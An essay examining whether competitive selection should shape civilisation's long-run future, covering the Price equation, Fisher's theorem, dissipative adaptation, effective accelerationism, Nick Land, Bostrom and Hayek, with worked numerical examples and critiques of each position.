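# Should competitive selection guide the long-run future?

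## What competitive selection is and what the dispute is about

Competitive selection is the process by which variants become more common because they survive, grow or are copied more than their rivals. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, and later writers applied the idea to firms, states, cultures and software. It matters for the long-run future because competition could continue for many thousands of years, while most laws and plans last for decades and a few for centuries. Over that time, a small but steady advantage for one way of living may determine what exists more than anyone's intentions do. Some writers conclude that civilisation should accept this process or even speed it up, while others want to restrain or redirect it.

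The spread of farming is a favourite example. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, tells it roughly as follows. Land yields more food under crops than under hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people, and when growing populations fought over land the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race"; Assadi answers that it was no mistake, since nobody chose it. (The role of competition here is a plausible reading of the evidence, and Assadi claims no more for it than that.)

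Present-day societies seem to keep many practices that competition would not favour. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, probably at some cost to their economies, and old constitutions and religions still shape behaviour without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi accepts this but doubts that it will last. Income per head is now far above subsistence, so people can afford costly preferences. If growth reaches a limit and population keeps rising, they will no longer be able to. Technology also changes too fast at present for any one set of institutions to spread everywhere before conditions shift, but a slowdown would give selection time to take effect. Both arguments are conditional, and the first depends on people (or their successors) having many more children than people in rich countries now do.

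### The conditions for selection

The usual statement of what selection requires comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. It has three parts:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Differing rates of spread: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

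Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary, while proposing new formulations of his own.

Selection does not require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than either can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, though neither takes anything from the other. Selection also does not require a particular mechanism of inheritance. Traits can be passed on through genes, teaching or imitation, which is why the concept applies far beyond biology. A unit of selection is anything that competes and leaves copies.

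| Unit of selection | Variation | Inheritance | Differing rates of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | Versions of a gene differ between organisms | Organisms pass on copies of their DNA | Carriers of some versions leave more offspring |
| Firm | Firms differ in costs, pay and working habits | Habits persist as a firm grows, and imitators adopt them | Some firms expand while others close |
| State | States differ in taxes, armies and laws | Institutions outlast rulers and pass to conquered lands | Some states gain people and territory |
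| Culture | Groups differ in beliefs and family size | Parents and teachers pass on norms | Some groups raise more children or win more converts |
| Copied software | Versions differ in design and behaviour | Developers copy and modify earlier versions | Users and developers copy some versions far more often |

The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, are a clear cultural example of competitive selection. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) attributes their expansion to very high fertility, averaging nine children per woman.

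The evidence for software is newer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and traced their family trees. Models in the same family resembled each other significantly, which is evidence of both variation and inheritance. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies all three of Lewontin's conditions to the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Platforms keep and refine the versions that hold users' attention and discontinue the rest, whatever the effect on users.

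In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built small language models that reproduce. Given a fixed prompt, each model writes a program that trains a new model to write the same program. Writing errors act as mutations. Most were fatal, because nearly any change to working code breaks it. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the models copy but the computer never executes, and a harmless misspelling appeared there. All 20 of the mutant's offspring carried it. In further tests, selection improved such models. Hintze argues that a model that copies its own file exactly does not evolve, because copying adds no variation. This is true of a single lineage, but where many different programs already exist, the more popular ones can still displace the others through exact copying, although no new variants arise.

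In all these cases, fitness is a variant's expected rate of survival and copying in a given environment. It does not measure worth, and it can change when the environment does. Lewontin describes a test-tube experiment in which, in the presence of an inhibiting chemical, an RNA molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present.

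It also matters which unit is being selected. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a variant particle inside the cell makes more copies of itself than its normal counterpart does, but a mould that carries only the variant dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the variant, while selection among moulds works against it. Selection among groups can conflict in the same way with selection among their members. The thing that gets passed on can also differ from the thing that interacts with the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* discusses this for genes and organisms, and in business the equivalents might be a working habit and the firm that practises it.

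None of this shows that selection explains any particular trend. Lewontin complained in 1970 that biologists had more than enough theory about selection on units other than the individual, but almost no direct verification. Anyone who explains the rise of a state or an ideology by its fitness needs direct evidence too.

### Drift and deliberate choice

A variant can also become common by luck. Drift is change in what is common that selection did not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large sample will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may not, and over repeated draws the proportions wander even though no colour has an advantage. If the person takes off the blindfold and picks out the red balls, colour affects the result, and the process is selection. Biologists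 and philosophers still dispute the exact definition of drift. On one leading account, a process is selection if inherited differences between variants affected their success, and drift if those differences were irrelevant to it.

Both selection and chance shape culture. Earlier researchers found that baby names and pottery designs spread through random copying. *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems* cites those findings but concludes that random copying alone cannot explain how quickly some signs take over among people who communicate with one another. Chance matters more in small populations. The world has only about two hundred states, so the survival of a particular kind of state is weaker evidence of its fitness than the survival of a strain of bacteria would be.

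Deliberate choice differs from both. If the directors of every firm read research on rest and lengthen holidays, average leisure rises even though no firm has outgrown another. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems between selection among existing models and learned improvements that later models inherit.

In practice, choice and selection mix. Some of the foragers in Assadi's account decided to farm under pressure from neighbours who might otherwise have taken their land. An AI developer who tests ten candidate models and keeps one is making a choice, and is also part of the environment in which models compete. The fact that people made choices along the way is therefore weak evidence that anyone chose the outcome, since a series of deliberate choices can add up to a result that nobody wanted.

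### The arithmetic of selection

George Price, an American chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a compact way to write down what selection does to an average. Suppose a population contains several types. Type *i* makes up a share qᵢ of the population, has an amount zᵢ of some trait, and has fitness wᵢ. Write z̄ for the average of the trait and w̄ for average fitness. If copies are exact, the change in the average over one round is

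**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄**

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive when types with more of the trait tend to be fitter, negative when they tend to be less fit, and zero when neither holds.

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) gives the full derivation. After one round, the share of type *i* is qᵢwᵢ/w̄, because each type grows in proportion to its fitness. The new average of the trait is therefore Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, gives (Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄)/w̄. The numerator is, by definition, the covariance between fitness and the trait.

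When copies are not exact, the equation needs a second term for the changes that arise between parent and offspring. This term covers the change made by the directors who lengthen the holidays. The derivation requires only a rule that links each item in the later population to one in the earlier, so it is not limited to genes or even to reproduction. A firm, for example, can count as its own descendant from one year to the next.

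In a simple example, all firms start at the same size. Half spend 20% of their income on leisure for their staff and don't grow, so their fitness, or growth factor, is 1.0. The other half spend nothing on leisure and have a fitness of 1.1. Average leisure is 10% and average fitness is 1.05. The average of fitness times leisure is half of 1.0 × 20 plus half of 1.1 × 0, or 10. The covariance of fitness and leisure is 10 minus 1.05 × 10, or −0.5 percentage points. Dividing this by the average fitness of 1.05 gives a fall of about 0.48 points, so average leisure, weighted by firm size, drops from 10% to about 9.5% in one round.

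If the growth factors stay as they are, average leisure is about 5.6% after ten rounds and below 0.2% after fifty. The average falls because the leisure-giving firms become a vanishing part of a larger economy, even though none of them has shrunk and no firm has changed its policy. Bostrom distinguishes this kind of loss, in which a type persists indefinitely while its share of the world's population and wealth declines towards nothing, from the kind in which a type runs out of resources and dies out. He regards even the milder kind as a disaster if the losers are the ones whose lives are worth having, because of what they could have done with the resources that went elsewhere.

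What people value enters the formula only if it covaries with fitness. Even if everyone in the example preferred leisure, the result would be the same unless that preference affected fitness. If rested staff worked so much better that the two growth factors changed places, average leisure would rise to about 10.5%. Customers who favour generous employers, or a tax on firms that offer no leisure, could have a similar effect. The equation gives no reason to expect the things people care about to win or to lose. That depends on how each is associated with growth and survival under a given set of rules, which is an empirical question.

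Some critics find the equation empty for this reason. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, agrees that the equation predicts nothing but defends it as a general definition of selection that covers every case. He also recommends reading fitness as an expected value, so a fire that happens to destroy several leisure-giving firms does not count as selection against leisure. For the long-run question, the equation helps show how a small difference in growth could remove something valuable from the world, but it does not establish that the difference exists or would stay the same over fifty rounds. Fitness often depends on what else is common. For example, the last few firms to offer leisure might have their pick of the best workers.

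### What the sides disagree about

Assadi calls the outcome at issue an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors pushes the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The result must differ greatly and lastingly from what the dominant actors would have picked beforehand if they could have set the course. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts as a choice, and so does competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as an election or a regulated market.

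Assadi argues that such a future is hard to rule out, but the concept is "not defined in normative terms", and an unchosen future could turn out well. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the bad case, in which competition permanently and drastically reduces how good the future can be.

People in this dispute often conflate three claims: that selection will shape the future, that it will shape the future well, and that we ought to let it. Each can be true without the next. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter, but the outcome would still not be good. Predicting how good the outcome will be also doesn't settle whether we should allow selection to continue. Someone could expect it to produce a splendid civilisation and still object to what it did to people on the way. Someone could also expect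 a mediocre result and leave the process alone because they think any power strong enough to stop it would be more dangerous.

Effective accelerationism is a movement that wants faster technological and economic growth. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a statement of the movement's views, shows how easily the claims merge. It begins with a claim about physics, that the universe favours arrangements of matter which capture more energy and replicate better. It then describes the result as greater and smarter civilisations, and makes accelerating this process a goal. Each of these two further steps needs a premise that the previous one does not supply.

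Accelerationists hold two of the four positions in this dispute. The first is that nature has a direction and we should follow it. The second, which does not depend on their physics, is that competition discovers solutions no planner could find, so central control will usually do worse. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Neo Social Darwinism* that anything you want to promote long after your death will need carriers that last, so you should study selection and work through it, whatever your ultimate ends. Bostrom holds that we have no good reason to trust where unguided selection leads, and that if its default course would eliminate what we value, humanity should coordinate to change which traits are fit.

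## The argument that nature has a direction we should follow

The oldest argument for trusting selection is that it leads to something better. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", developed an influential early version. He believed that everything from nebulae to societies develops from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied. He derived this law from a physical principle he called the persistence of force, and concluded in *First Principles* (1862) that evolution could end only in the greatest perfection and the most complete happiness. His modern successors rely on newer physics, and some do not expect the outcome to be good for humans.

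### Capital and intelligence as their own purpose

The English philosopher Nick Land gives the bleakest version of this argument. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which commerce pays for industry, industry creates more to trade, and each turn enlarges the next. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct any departure from a set temperature, but nothing corrects Land's loop. He thinks the loop has no meaning beyond its own growth, and that humanity is "its temporary host, not its master". He also thinks events are moving faster than institutions can deliberate, so by the time people agree they must do something, it will probably be too late.

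Land applies similar reasoning to minds. He argues against the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had pointed out that some drives, such as self-preservation, efficiency and the acquisition of resources, are useful for nearly every goal. Most people treat these as means. In "Against Orthogonality", Land replies that they are the only real ends, because nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating something that began as a means. As the blog essay *Of Machines and Monkeys* explains, someone who accepts orthogonality will think that a mind pursuing resources for their own sake has let a means replace its proper end, whereas Land thinks there was never a higher end to replace. And since intelligence is the most useful means, he expects a mind devoted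 to improving its own intelligence to outcompete one that serves any other goal.

Land also offers a thought experiment in which Gandhi can take a pill that will make him vastly more intelligent but may change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land argues that refusing the pill means trusting something more than intelligence as a guide to what is right, and he thinks that position contradicts itself.

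This argument has some support, since people who learn a great deal often do revise their values. But the fact that nearly every goal requires resources does not show that there are no other goals. An agent that gathers resources to make music and one that gathers them for their own sake may behave alike for a very long time, until the first uses some of its resources for music. Land's conclusion depends on how much this puts the first agent at a competitive disadvantage, and he gives no estimate. Gandhi also has more than two options. He could look for a pill with more predictable effects, or learn more about how values change before taking one.

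### The effective accelerationists' argument

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but it is far more cheerful about the result. Its argument has six steps:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy, or disorder. This is dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England.
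2. Evolution is a special case. Living things replicate because many copies capture and use up free energy faster than one.
3. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. It finds patterns in the environment that lead to resources, and beyond some threshold of scale it becomes conscious.
4. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. Capitalism moves resources towards those that are useful to civilisation as a whole, so it is itself a kind of intelligence.
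5. Adaptation depends on variance. By Fisher's theorem, a population with more variation in fitness improves faster, while central control reduces variation and so falls behind in the long run.
6. People should therefore help the process along instead of slowing it down.

The movement calls this following the "will of the universe". It has no special loyalty to biology and expects that consciousness will have to move to other hardware to spread to the stars. The computer scientist Richard Sutton holds a similar view and wants humanity to plan for succession by AI.

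The argument is attractive because one principle seems to connect molecules, minds and markets. Scientists outside the movement have noticed the resemblance too. Buchanan (2015), in *Dissipate to replicate*, observes that human societies have something like a metabolism, with energy use that follows regular laws as economies grow. He adds that total energy use has always risen, even as people have become more efficient. He thinks this fits England's picture "at least crudely", but leaves open ("Who knows") whether a general principle of physics lies behind it.

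### What England's result covers

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, ask which arrangement a collection of particles will probably reach when something outside keeps pushing it. They start from a result the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999: a sequence of microscopic events that releases heat into its surroundings is more likely than its reverse, by a factor that grows exponentially with the amount of heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of effective accelerationism posted on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with billiards. Friction stops the balls and warms the cloth. For the shot to run backwards, the atoms of the cloth would all have to return that heat by pushing the balls at just the right moments.

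The next step is to compare two outcomes, A and B, that a system might reach from the same start in the same time. With some simplifying assumptions, this gives

**ln[P(A) / P(B)] = Δln Ω + Δln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ**

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two outcomes, and each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. If the right-hand side is positive, A is more likely than B.

| Quantity | What it measures | Which outcome it favours |
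|---|---|---|
| Ω, internal entropy | How many microscopic arrangements count as the outcome | The one with more arrangements, which is usually the more disordered |
| R, ease of return | The chance of going back to the start in the same time, with the outside force run in reverse | The one with the easier way back, because low barriers speed up travel in both directions |
| Ψ, average dissipation | The average heat released on the way, divided by the temperature | The one whose formation released more heat |
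| Φ, fluctuations | A correction for how much that heat varies from one path to another | The one whose formation released heat more reliably |

Perunov, Marsland and England (2016) later published a revised version under the same title. According to the forum critique, the revision replaces internal entropy with a measure of how far each outcome is from thermal equilibrium, and counts only dissipated work as dissipation. The four competing influences remain much the same.

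A simple model in the 2014 version shows how heat and direction are connected. A particle sits between two barriers of equal height. An outside force makes the left-hand barrier and the energy level beyond it rise and fall together, while everything on the right stays still. The particle tends to jump left when that barrier is low, and because the level beyond it is also low then, the jump releases heat. Afterwards the level and the barrier rise together, so the particle still faces a full-height barrier to get back. If the barriers are ten times the typical thermal energy, the paper's formula gives about 27 leftward jumps for every rightward one, averaged over a cycle.

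Some evidence from larger systems also supports the idea. Perunov and colleagues report a simulated mixture of chemicals that came to resonate at a frequency set by the force driving it. They also cite an experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light and became tuned to it. These results suggest that matter can adapt to an energy source without reproduction or natural selection.

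The effective accelerationists go much further when they conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures more free energy. They keep the dissipation term and drop the other three. Suppose that A releases enough more heat than B to add 5 to the right-hand side. A's larger fluctuations subtract 3, and it has about 1/400 as many arrangements as B, which subtracts another 6. If returning is equally easy from both, the total is −4, and B is about 55 times as likely as A even though A dissipates more. Some dissipation has no effect on the total, because when a system absorbs energy and releases heat but repeatedly returns to the same state, the average and the fluctuations cancel out.

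The equation also concerns the heat released while an outcome forms, and does not guarantee that the outcome will keep releasing heat afterwards. A wine glass that resonates with a loud note absorbs energy until it shatters, and the pieces then absorb much less. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), which calls dissipative adaptation "somewhat controversial", cites a simulation by Kachman, Owen and England in which chemicals absorbed a lot of energy on the way to end states that were worse at absorbing it than the states before them. The same work notes that Crooks's result favours a work-absorbing path over its own reversal, but does not necessarily favour it over an entirely different route from the same starting point.

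Perunov and colleagues bridge that gap by assuming that a system has a great many possible outcomes which are equally large and equally easy to reach but differ widely in dissipation. They call the extension to complex systems a "plausibility argument". The likely outcomes should then look as if they had been selected for reliable dissipation. Even if this is right, the equation has no term for complexity, let alone intelligence. Their own examples of structures that might fit include sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes. They also say it would be meaningless to ask whether a blue whale is fitter than the plankton in the same ocean.

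Step 2 of the argument, the link to evolution, is sounder. In an earlier paper, England showed that self-copying must release some minimum amount of heat each time, so a replicator that takes over by exponential growth will also release a lot of heat. But this minimum does not mean that releasing more heat is an advantage. If two bacteria divide equally fast and food is short, the one that needs less food will normally outcompete the other.

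### Trees, planets and the universe

The forum critique accepts England's derivation and applies it to particular cases, such as a tree and its soil inside a barrier that only radiation can cross. Sunlight supplies the energy, and the ground and air outside are the heat bath. The leaves store some of the light's energy as sugar, which the tree later burns, so nearly all of the energy ends up as heat. Without the tree, the light would warm the soil directly and its energy would still become heat, so dissipation gives the tree little or no advantage. The critique concludes that the plot should end up bare in the long run, because dead matter is closer to equilibrium.

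The first half of this argument is nearly right when checked against England's paper. The equation uses the total heat released over the period, which is similar with or without a tree. The totals are not identical because different arrangements of matter absorb different amounts of energy from the same source. Trees on pale sand would absorb more sunlight than the sand alone, but trees on black soil might absorb less than the soil alone. The second half is less secure because nobody has calculated the internal entropy or the ease of return for a tree, so the equation does not predict the bare plot either. As the critique acknowledges, the example also rules out reproduction beyond the plot, though forests last by reproducing.

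The critique's second example is the Earth, which absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space whether or not anything lives on it. Mercury receives roughly the same total energy, because it is smaller but closer to the Sun, and it is lifeless. This refutes the crude idea that a large flow of energy will produce life. It is a weaker test of England's equation, because the equation compares two possible futures of one system, and Mercury is a different system with different materials and temperatures.

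In any case, neither planet fits the theory closely. The derivation assumes a heat bath at one constant temperature, weakly coupled to the system, and an outside force that follows a set pattern over time. Sunlight is heat radiation from a hot body, so treating it as such a force is an idealisation. The simplified equation also assumes that the system has been driven for long enough to lose the details of its starting arrangement, but life on Earth has kept some of its chemistry for billions of years. Whether life arises on a barren planet depends on that kind of chemical detail, which the equation does not supply. According to the critique, someone would still have to study the chemistry of silicon to find out whether silicon-based life could arise at 200 °C.

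The theory does not apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside the universe is driving it. Entropy would also be a strange guide to what the universe favours. The critique cites Egan and Lineweaver's 2010 inventory of cosmic entropy, in which the boundary of the observable universe ranks first, black holes second and stars tenth, about 44 orders of magnitude below the top. Dropping nutrients into any ordinary black hole would create far more entropy than letting bacteria feed on them.

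The effective accelerationists could answer that they want free energy converted into "utility", and that a black hole has none. That is a reasonable goal, but utility does not appear in the physics, so they are choosing among dissipative futures by their own values. Whether they should is an ethical question that thermodynamics does not settle. The critique adds that nature's preference cannot be very strong if we can choose whether to follow it, since we have no such choice about gravity.

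### Fisher's theorem and the value of variance

The biological part of the argument uses the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In modern terms, the rate at which natural selection raises average fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. This is the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes, and the part that offspring inherit most predictably. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives a looser version, in which the whole change in average fitness is proportional to the variance.

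With exact copying and fixed fitnesses, a similar result follows from the Price equation. If the trait is fitness itself, its covariance with fitness is the variance of fitness, so average fitness changes by the variance divided by the average, or Var(w) / w̄. For example, if half of a population has a fitness of 1.0 and half has 1.2, the average is 1.10 and the variance is 0.01. After one round, the fitter type makes up 0.6/1.1 of the population, or about 54.5%, and the average has risen to about 1.109. This gain of about 0.009 equals 0.01/1.10, the variance divided by the original average.

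The rise in average fitness levels off because selection uses up the variation that drives it. After ten rounds, the fitter type makes up 86% of the population and average fitness is 1.17, and it can never exceed 1.2. The accelerationists see this as a reason to keep variation high, and they have a point, because a population with no variation cannot adapt through selection when conditions change.

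But more variation is not always better. If the half at 1.0 were at 0.6 instead, the variance would be nine times as large, and the average would rise from 0.9 to 1.0 in one round, about eleven times as much as before. The average would still be below the 1.10 at which the first population began, and the ceiling would be the same. Variation helps to raise the ceiling only if some of the new variants are better than anything already there, and most may not be. Among the self-copying programs that Hintze built, most mutations were fatal.

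A deeper problem with using the theorem as a law of progress is that it may not imply that average fitness always increases. For decades many biologists thought it did, and they were puzzled because they could construct cases in which average fitness fell. In 1972 George Price, whose equation appears above, argued that they had misread Fisher, and the mathematician Warren Ewens later defended much the same interpretation. On their reading, the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from selection on gene frequencies, with the effects of the genes held constant. Everything else counts as what Fisher called the deterioration of the environment, which includes changes in climate but also crowding, better-adapted rivals and other consequences of selection itself.

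Extending the first example shows the difference. Suppose that the fitter type eats more, and that as it spreads the extra crowding lowers everyone's fitness by 0.01. Selection still contributes a gain of 0.009, as the theorem requires, but average fitness falls from 1.100 to about 1.099. If the crowding gets worse each round, the population can decline indefinitely without violating the theorem. Competition can therefore leave everyone worse off, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a population under selection will improve overall, even by the standard of fitness.

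### The record of past progress

One could argue from history rather than theory. Life began with simple replicators and went on to produce minds, language and science. The effective accelerationists make a version of this argument when they observe that we would not exist if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots. Bostrom uses "Panglossian" for the general view that the past record gives us good reason to expect evolution to keep leading in desirable directions. He agrees that the record shows a broad trend towards more complexity, knowledge and consciousness, on both geological and historical timescales.

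Bostrom's first objection is that observers would see such a record even if it were a fluke. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life arises, it dies out before anyone can wonder about its origins. Anyone who does wonder lives on one of the remaining planets and sees a long history of success. They would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded, so their history is no evidence that success is the norm rather than a fluke. He calls this an observation selection effect.

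The objection is strong, but it takes the existence of observers as given. Some philosophers instead treat our existence as evidence for theories on which there are more observers, and on that view the record would favour the optimist after all. The effect also hides only failures that would have prevented anyone from asking the question. People in 1500 could already wonder about the direction of history, so the effect does not explain away the gains in health and knowledge since then. Those gains are real evidence, but a few centuries is a short basis for projecting thousands of years ahead, and many of the gains came from deliberate efforts such as vaccination and sewers.

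Bostrom's second objection also applies to the recent record. Even if progress up to now was close to inevitable, it may not continue if the conditions that produced it change. Human minds evolved in bodies that could not be copied, among rivals with the same kind of brain, and both of those conditions could change.

He grants that a closer study of evolutionary history might avoid the selection effect. One way is to look at lineages other than our own, because our existence did not require crabs or crows to evolve in any particular direction. If selection generally favours intelligence, we should see evidence of that in those lineages too.

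### Does selection favour intelligence or consciousness?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, cites a finding that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild, which suggests that intelligence helps animals cope with new problems. Brains have also grown in several mammal lineages over the past 60 million years. Humans, a very intelligent species, have spread to every continent and now number more than eight billion.

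Klotz nevertheless doubts that general intelligence, meaning flexible problem-solving across many domains, has proved to be a good survival strategy. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion. Some sulphur-metabolising microbes have hardly changed in shape for 2.3 billion years. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. The comparison is a little unfair, because horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are whole groups of species, and mammals as a group are far older than we are. It still shows that selection can keep organisms simple for as long as complex life has existed. The human brain is also about 2% of the body's mass but uses roughly 20% of its energy at rest, and selection will not favour that energy use unless it brings some benefit.

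A trait that helps an individual may also endanger its species. Large-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction, according to a 2016 study that Klotz cites, because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. People cause much of the present danger to mammals, though, so the study may partly measure how well a species copes with us. Mass extinctions show a similar pattern. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Mammalian brains grew mainly afterwards, as mammals moved into the roles the dinosaurs had left. Klotz concedes that no animal alive then was clever enough to deflect an asteroid, and that a more advanced intelligence might do better. But the only species that could one day do so has also built nuclear weapons, and he suspects that such intelligence brings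 with it the power to destroy itself.

The most complex organisms alive today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this could happen without any tendency towards complexity. Life began close to the minimum complexity it needs to exist, so it had room to spread only towards greater complexity. Even if each lineage is as likely to become simpler as more complex, the maximum complexity will rise over time, while most living things remain bacteria. The evidence does not settle whether selection also pushes complexity upward. It does suggest that intelligence is a good solution to certain problems in certain environments, rather than the general outcome of selection.

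Effective accelerationists could fairly reply that a modern economy may be one of those environments. Firms already pay a great deal for intelligence, in people and in machines. But the value accelerationists see in the future also depends on consciousness, and their case is weakest on this point. They tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence, which can solve problems but feels nothing, because it will be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious minds.

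Bostrom describes how the opposite could happen. Suppose people can run their minds as software, and these minds can buy specialised modules for arithmetic, language or planning more cheaply than they can do the work themselves. Those that outsource more become more productive and displace the rest, including any that keep all their faculties as a hobby. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only a highly capable economy of parts in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom allows that the parts might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to count on it, since our kind of mind may be the best design only for a brain made of neurons.

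He also considers whether play, art or even consciousness might survive as a signal, much as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it. That too seems unreliable, because many such displays exist to attract mates, and software can copy itself without a mate. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches, and future agents might have an auditor inspect each other's abilities. Some signals also consume resources but have no value in themselves, as when rival chiefs publicly destroy property.

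Bostrom argues only that we should be agnostic about where selection will lead. Consciousness evolved in animals, so it was useful to them, or at least came with something that was. But to conclude that unconscious machines would lose, the accelerationists need evidence that consciousness makes a mind more capable or more efficient than any unconscious design that does the same work, and they offer none.

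## The argument that competition finds what no planner could

A person can favour competition without believing that it leads anywhere in particular. The usual reason is that nobody knows enough to design an economy or a set of customs from scratch, so it seems better to let people try many things and keep what works. The economist Friedrich Hayek developed the best-known version of this argument, which applies both to the knowledge that prices convey and to the knowledge that customs embody.

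### Knowledge in prices and in rules

Suppose a flood closes a large copper mine. The price of copper rises, and builders who have never heard of the flood use less copper or switch to aluminium. To get the same result, a planner would need to know how easily each builder could switch, and many builders wouldn't know that themselves until they tried because of the higher price. For this reason Hayek, in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), calls competition "a procedure of discovery". He argues that shared aims can coordinate a small band whose members know one another, but not millions of strangers adapting to events none of them foresaw.

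Markets in turn depend on rules about property, contracts and honesty. Hayek thinks nobody adopted these rules because they foresaw the benefits. People picked them up by imitation and often disliked them, because they conflict with instincts that suited small bands, such as sharing with companions and distrusting outsiders. But groups that happened to follow the rules grew richer and more numerous, and drew in people from elsewhere. Hayek writes, "These constraints selected us". A rule can therefore carry knowledge that no one can state, since it works for people who could not explain why.

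Hayek concludes that those who want to change established rules should bear the burden of proof. He allows criticism of any rule, provided it proceeds piece by piece. Unlike Spencer, he rejects laws of historical development, because cultural evolution adapts to events that no one can predict. He also denies that whatever survives must be good, citing the long survival of cockroaches.

Hayek is more adventurous in his earlier book, *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), where he writes that civilisation depends on "a maximum of opportunity for accidents to happen". Econlib's blog post *More Highlights* (2017) picks out an endnote in which Hayek quotes the physicist J. A. Wheeler's advice "to make the mistakes as fast as possible". Hayek adds that unfree societies benefit by learning from free ones, so an experiment can help people who took no part in it.

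Respect for old rules is hard to combine with enthusiasm for chance discoveries. One answer is to let a few people try something new while most carry on as before. This works when the failures are small and others can see them. If a restaurant fails, its customers eat elsewhere and its rivals learn from the failure. If a whole civilisation adopts the same untested practice and it fails, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. An old rule's record is also evidence only about the conditions in which people followed it. A custom that served farming villages for a thousand years may be useless or harmful in a society of software minds. Hayek's case for tradition therefore gives little support to hurrying civilisation into conditions that no tradition has faced.

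### Firms that succeed without knowing why

In 1950 the American economist Armen Alchian made a similar argument about firms. Economists often assume that firms maximise profit, although few executives know enough to do so. In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* (2017), the political theorist Samuel Bagg explains Alchian's answer. Firms that happen upon an efficient way of working earn more, attract investment and expand, and others copy them, while unlucky firms close. The survivors may look as though skilled managers had calculated everything, even if none did.

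For example, a bakery might do well because it lets staff swap shifts, which reduces absences, while its owner credits the new ovens. Rivals who buy the same ovens gain nothing, but if investors pay for more branches run the same way, shift-swapping spreads even though everyone has misunderstood why the bakery did well.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a profitable practice just because nobody can justify it. But it does not show that the practice is the best one possible, because a market can select only among practices that somebody has tried. Firms also survive for reasons other than efficiency. The bakery, for example, might owe some of its growth to a cheap lease. Bagg cites the economist Sidney Winter's point that, because of these other pressures, one cannot infer that the surviving firms maximise profit.

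### What counts as working

By this argument's standard, a firm succeeds if it makes money. Hayek judges groups by "the comparative increase of population and wealth". He accepts that some of the practices that spread may have involved infanticide or abandoning the old and sick, if that helped the rest of the group to multiply. He sees no real point in asking whether we like the results, since we never chose our morals.

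His main reason for keeping the market order is a different and better one. Billions of people now alive could not be fed without it, so abolishing it would condemn a large part of humanity to poverty and death. That is a powerful argument against abolishing markets, but it depends on caring about those people, not on markets having won. It would be an equally strong argument against a future winner of the competition that had no use for them.

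Population and wealth can also give conflicting measures of a group's success. Hayek observed that no fairly wealthy group shows runaway population growth, and that the fastest growth occurs among poor people at the edges of market economies. By number of children, the Hutterites have done better than the much richer societies around them. Low fertility is one reason Hanson worries about cultural drift. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues against Hayek that market-liberal morality is maladaptive and that he underestimated the importance of tribal goals.

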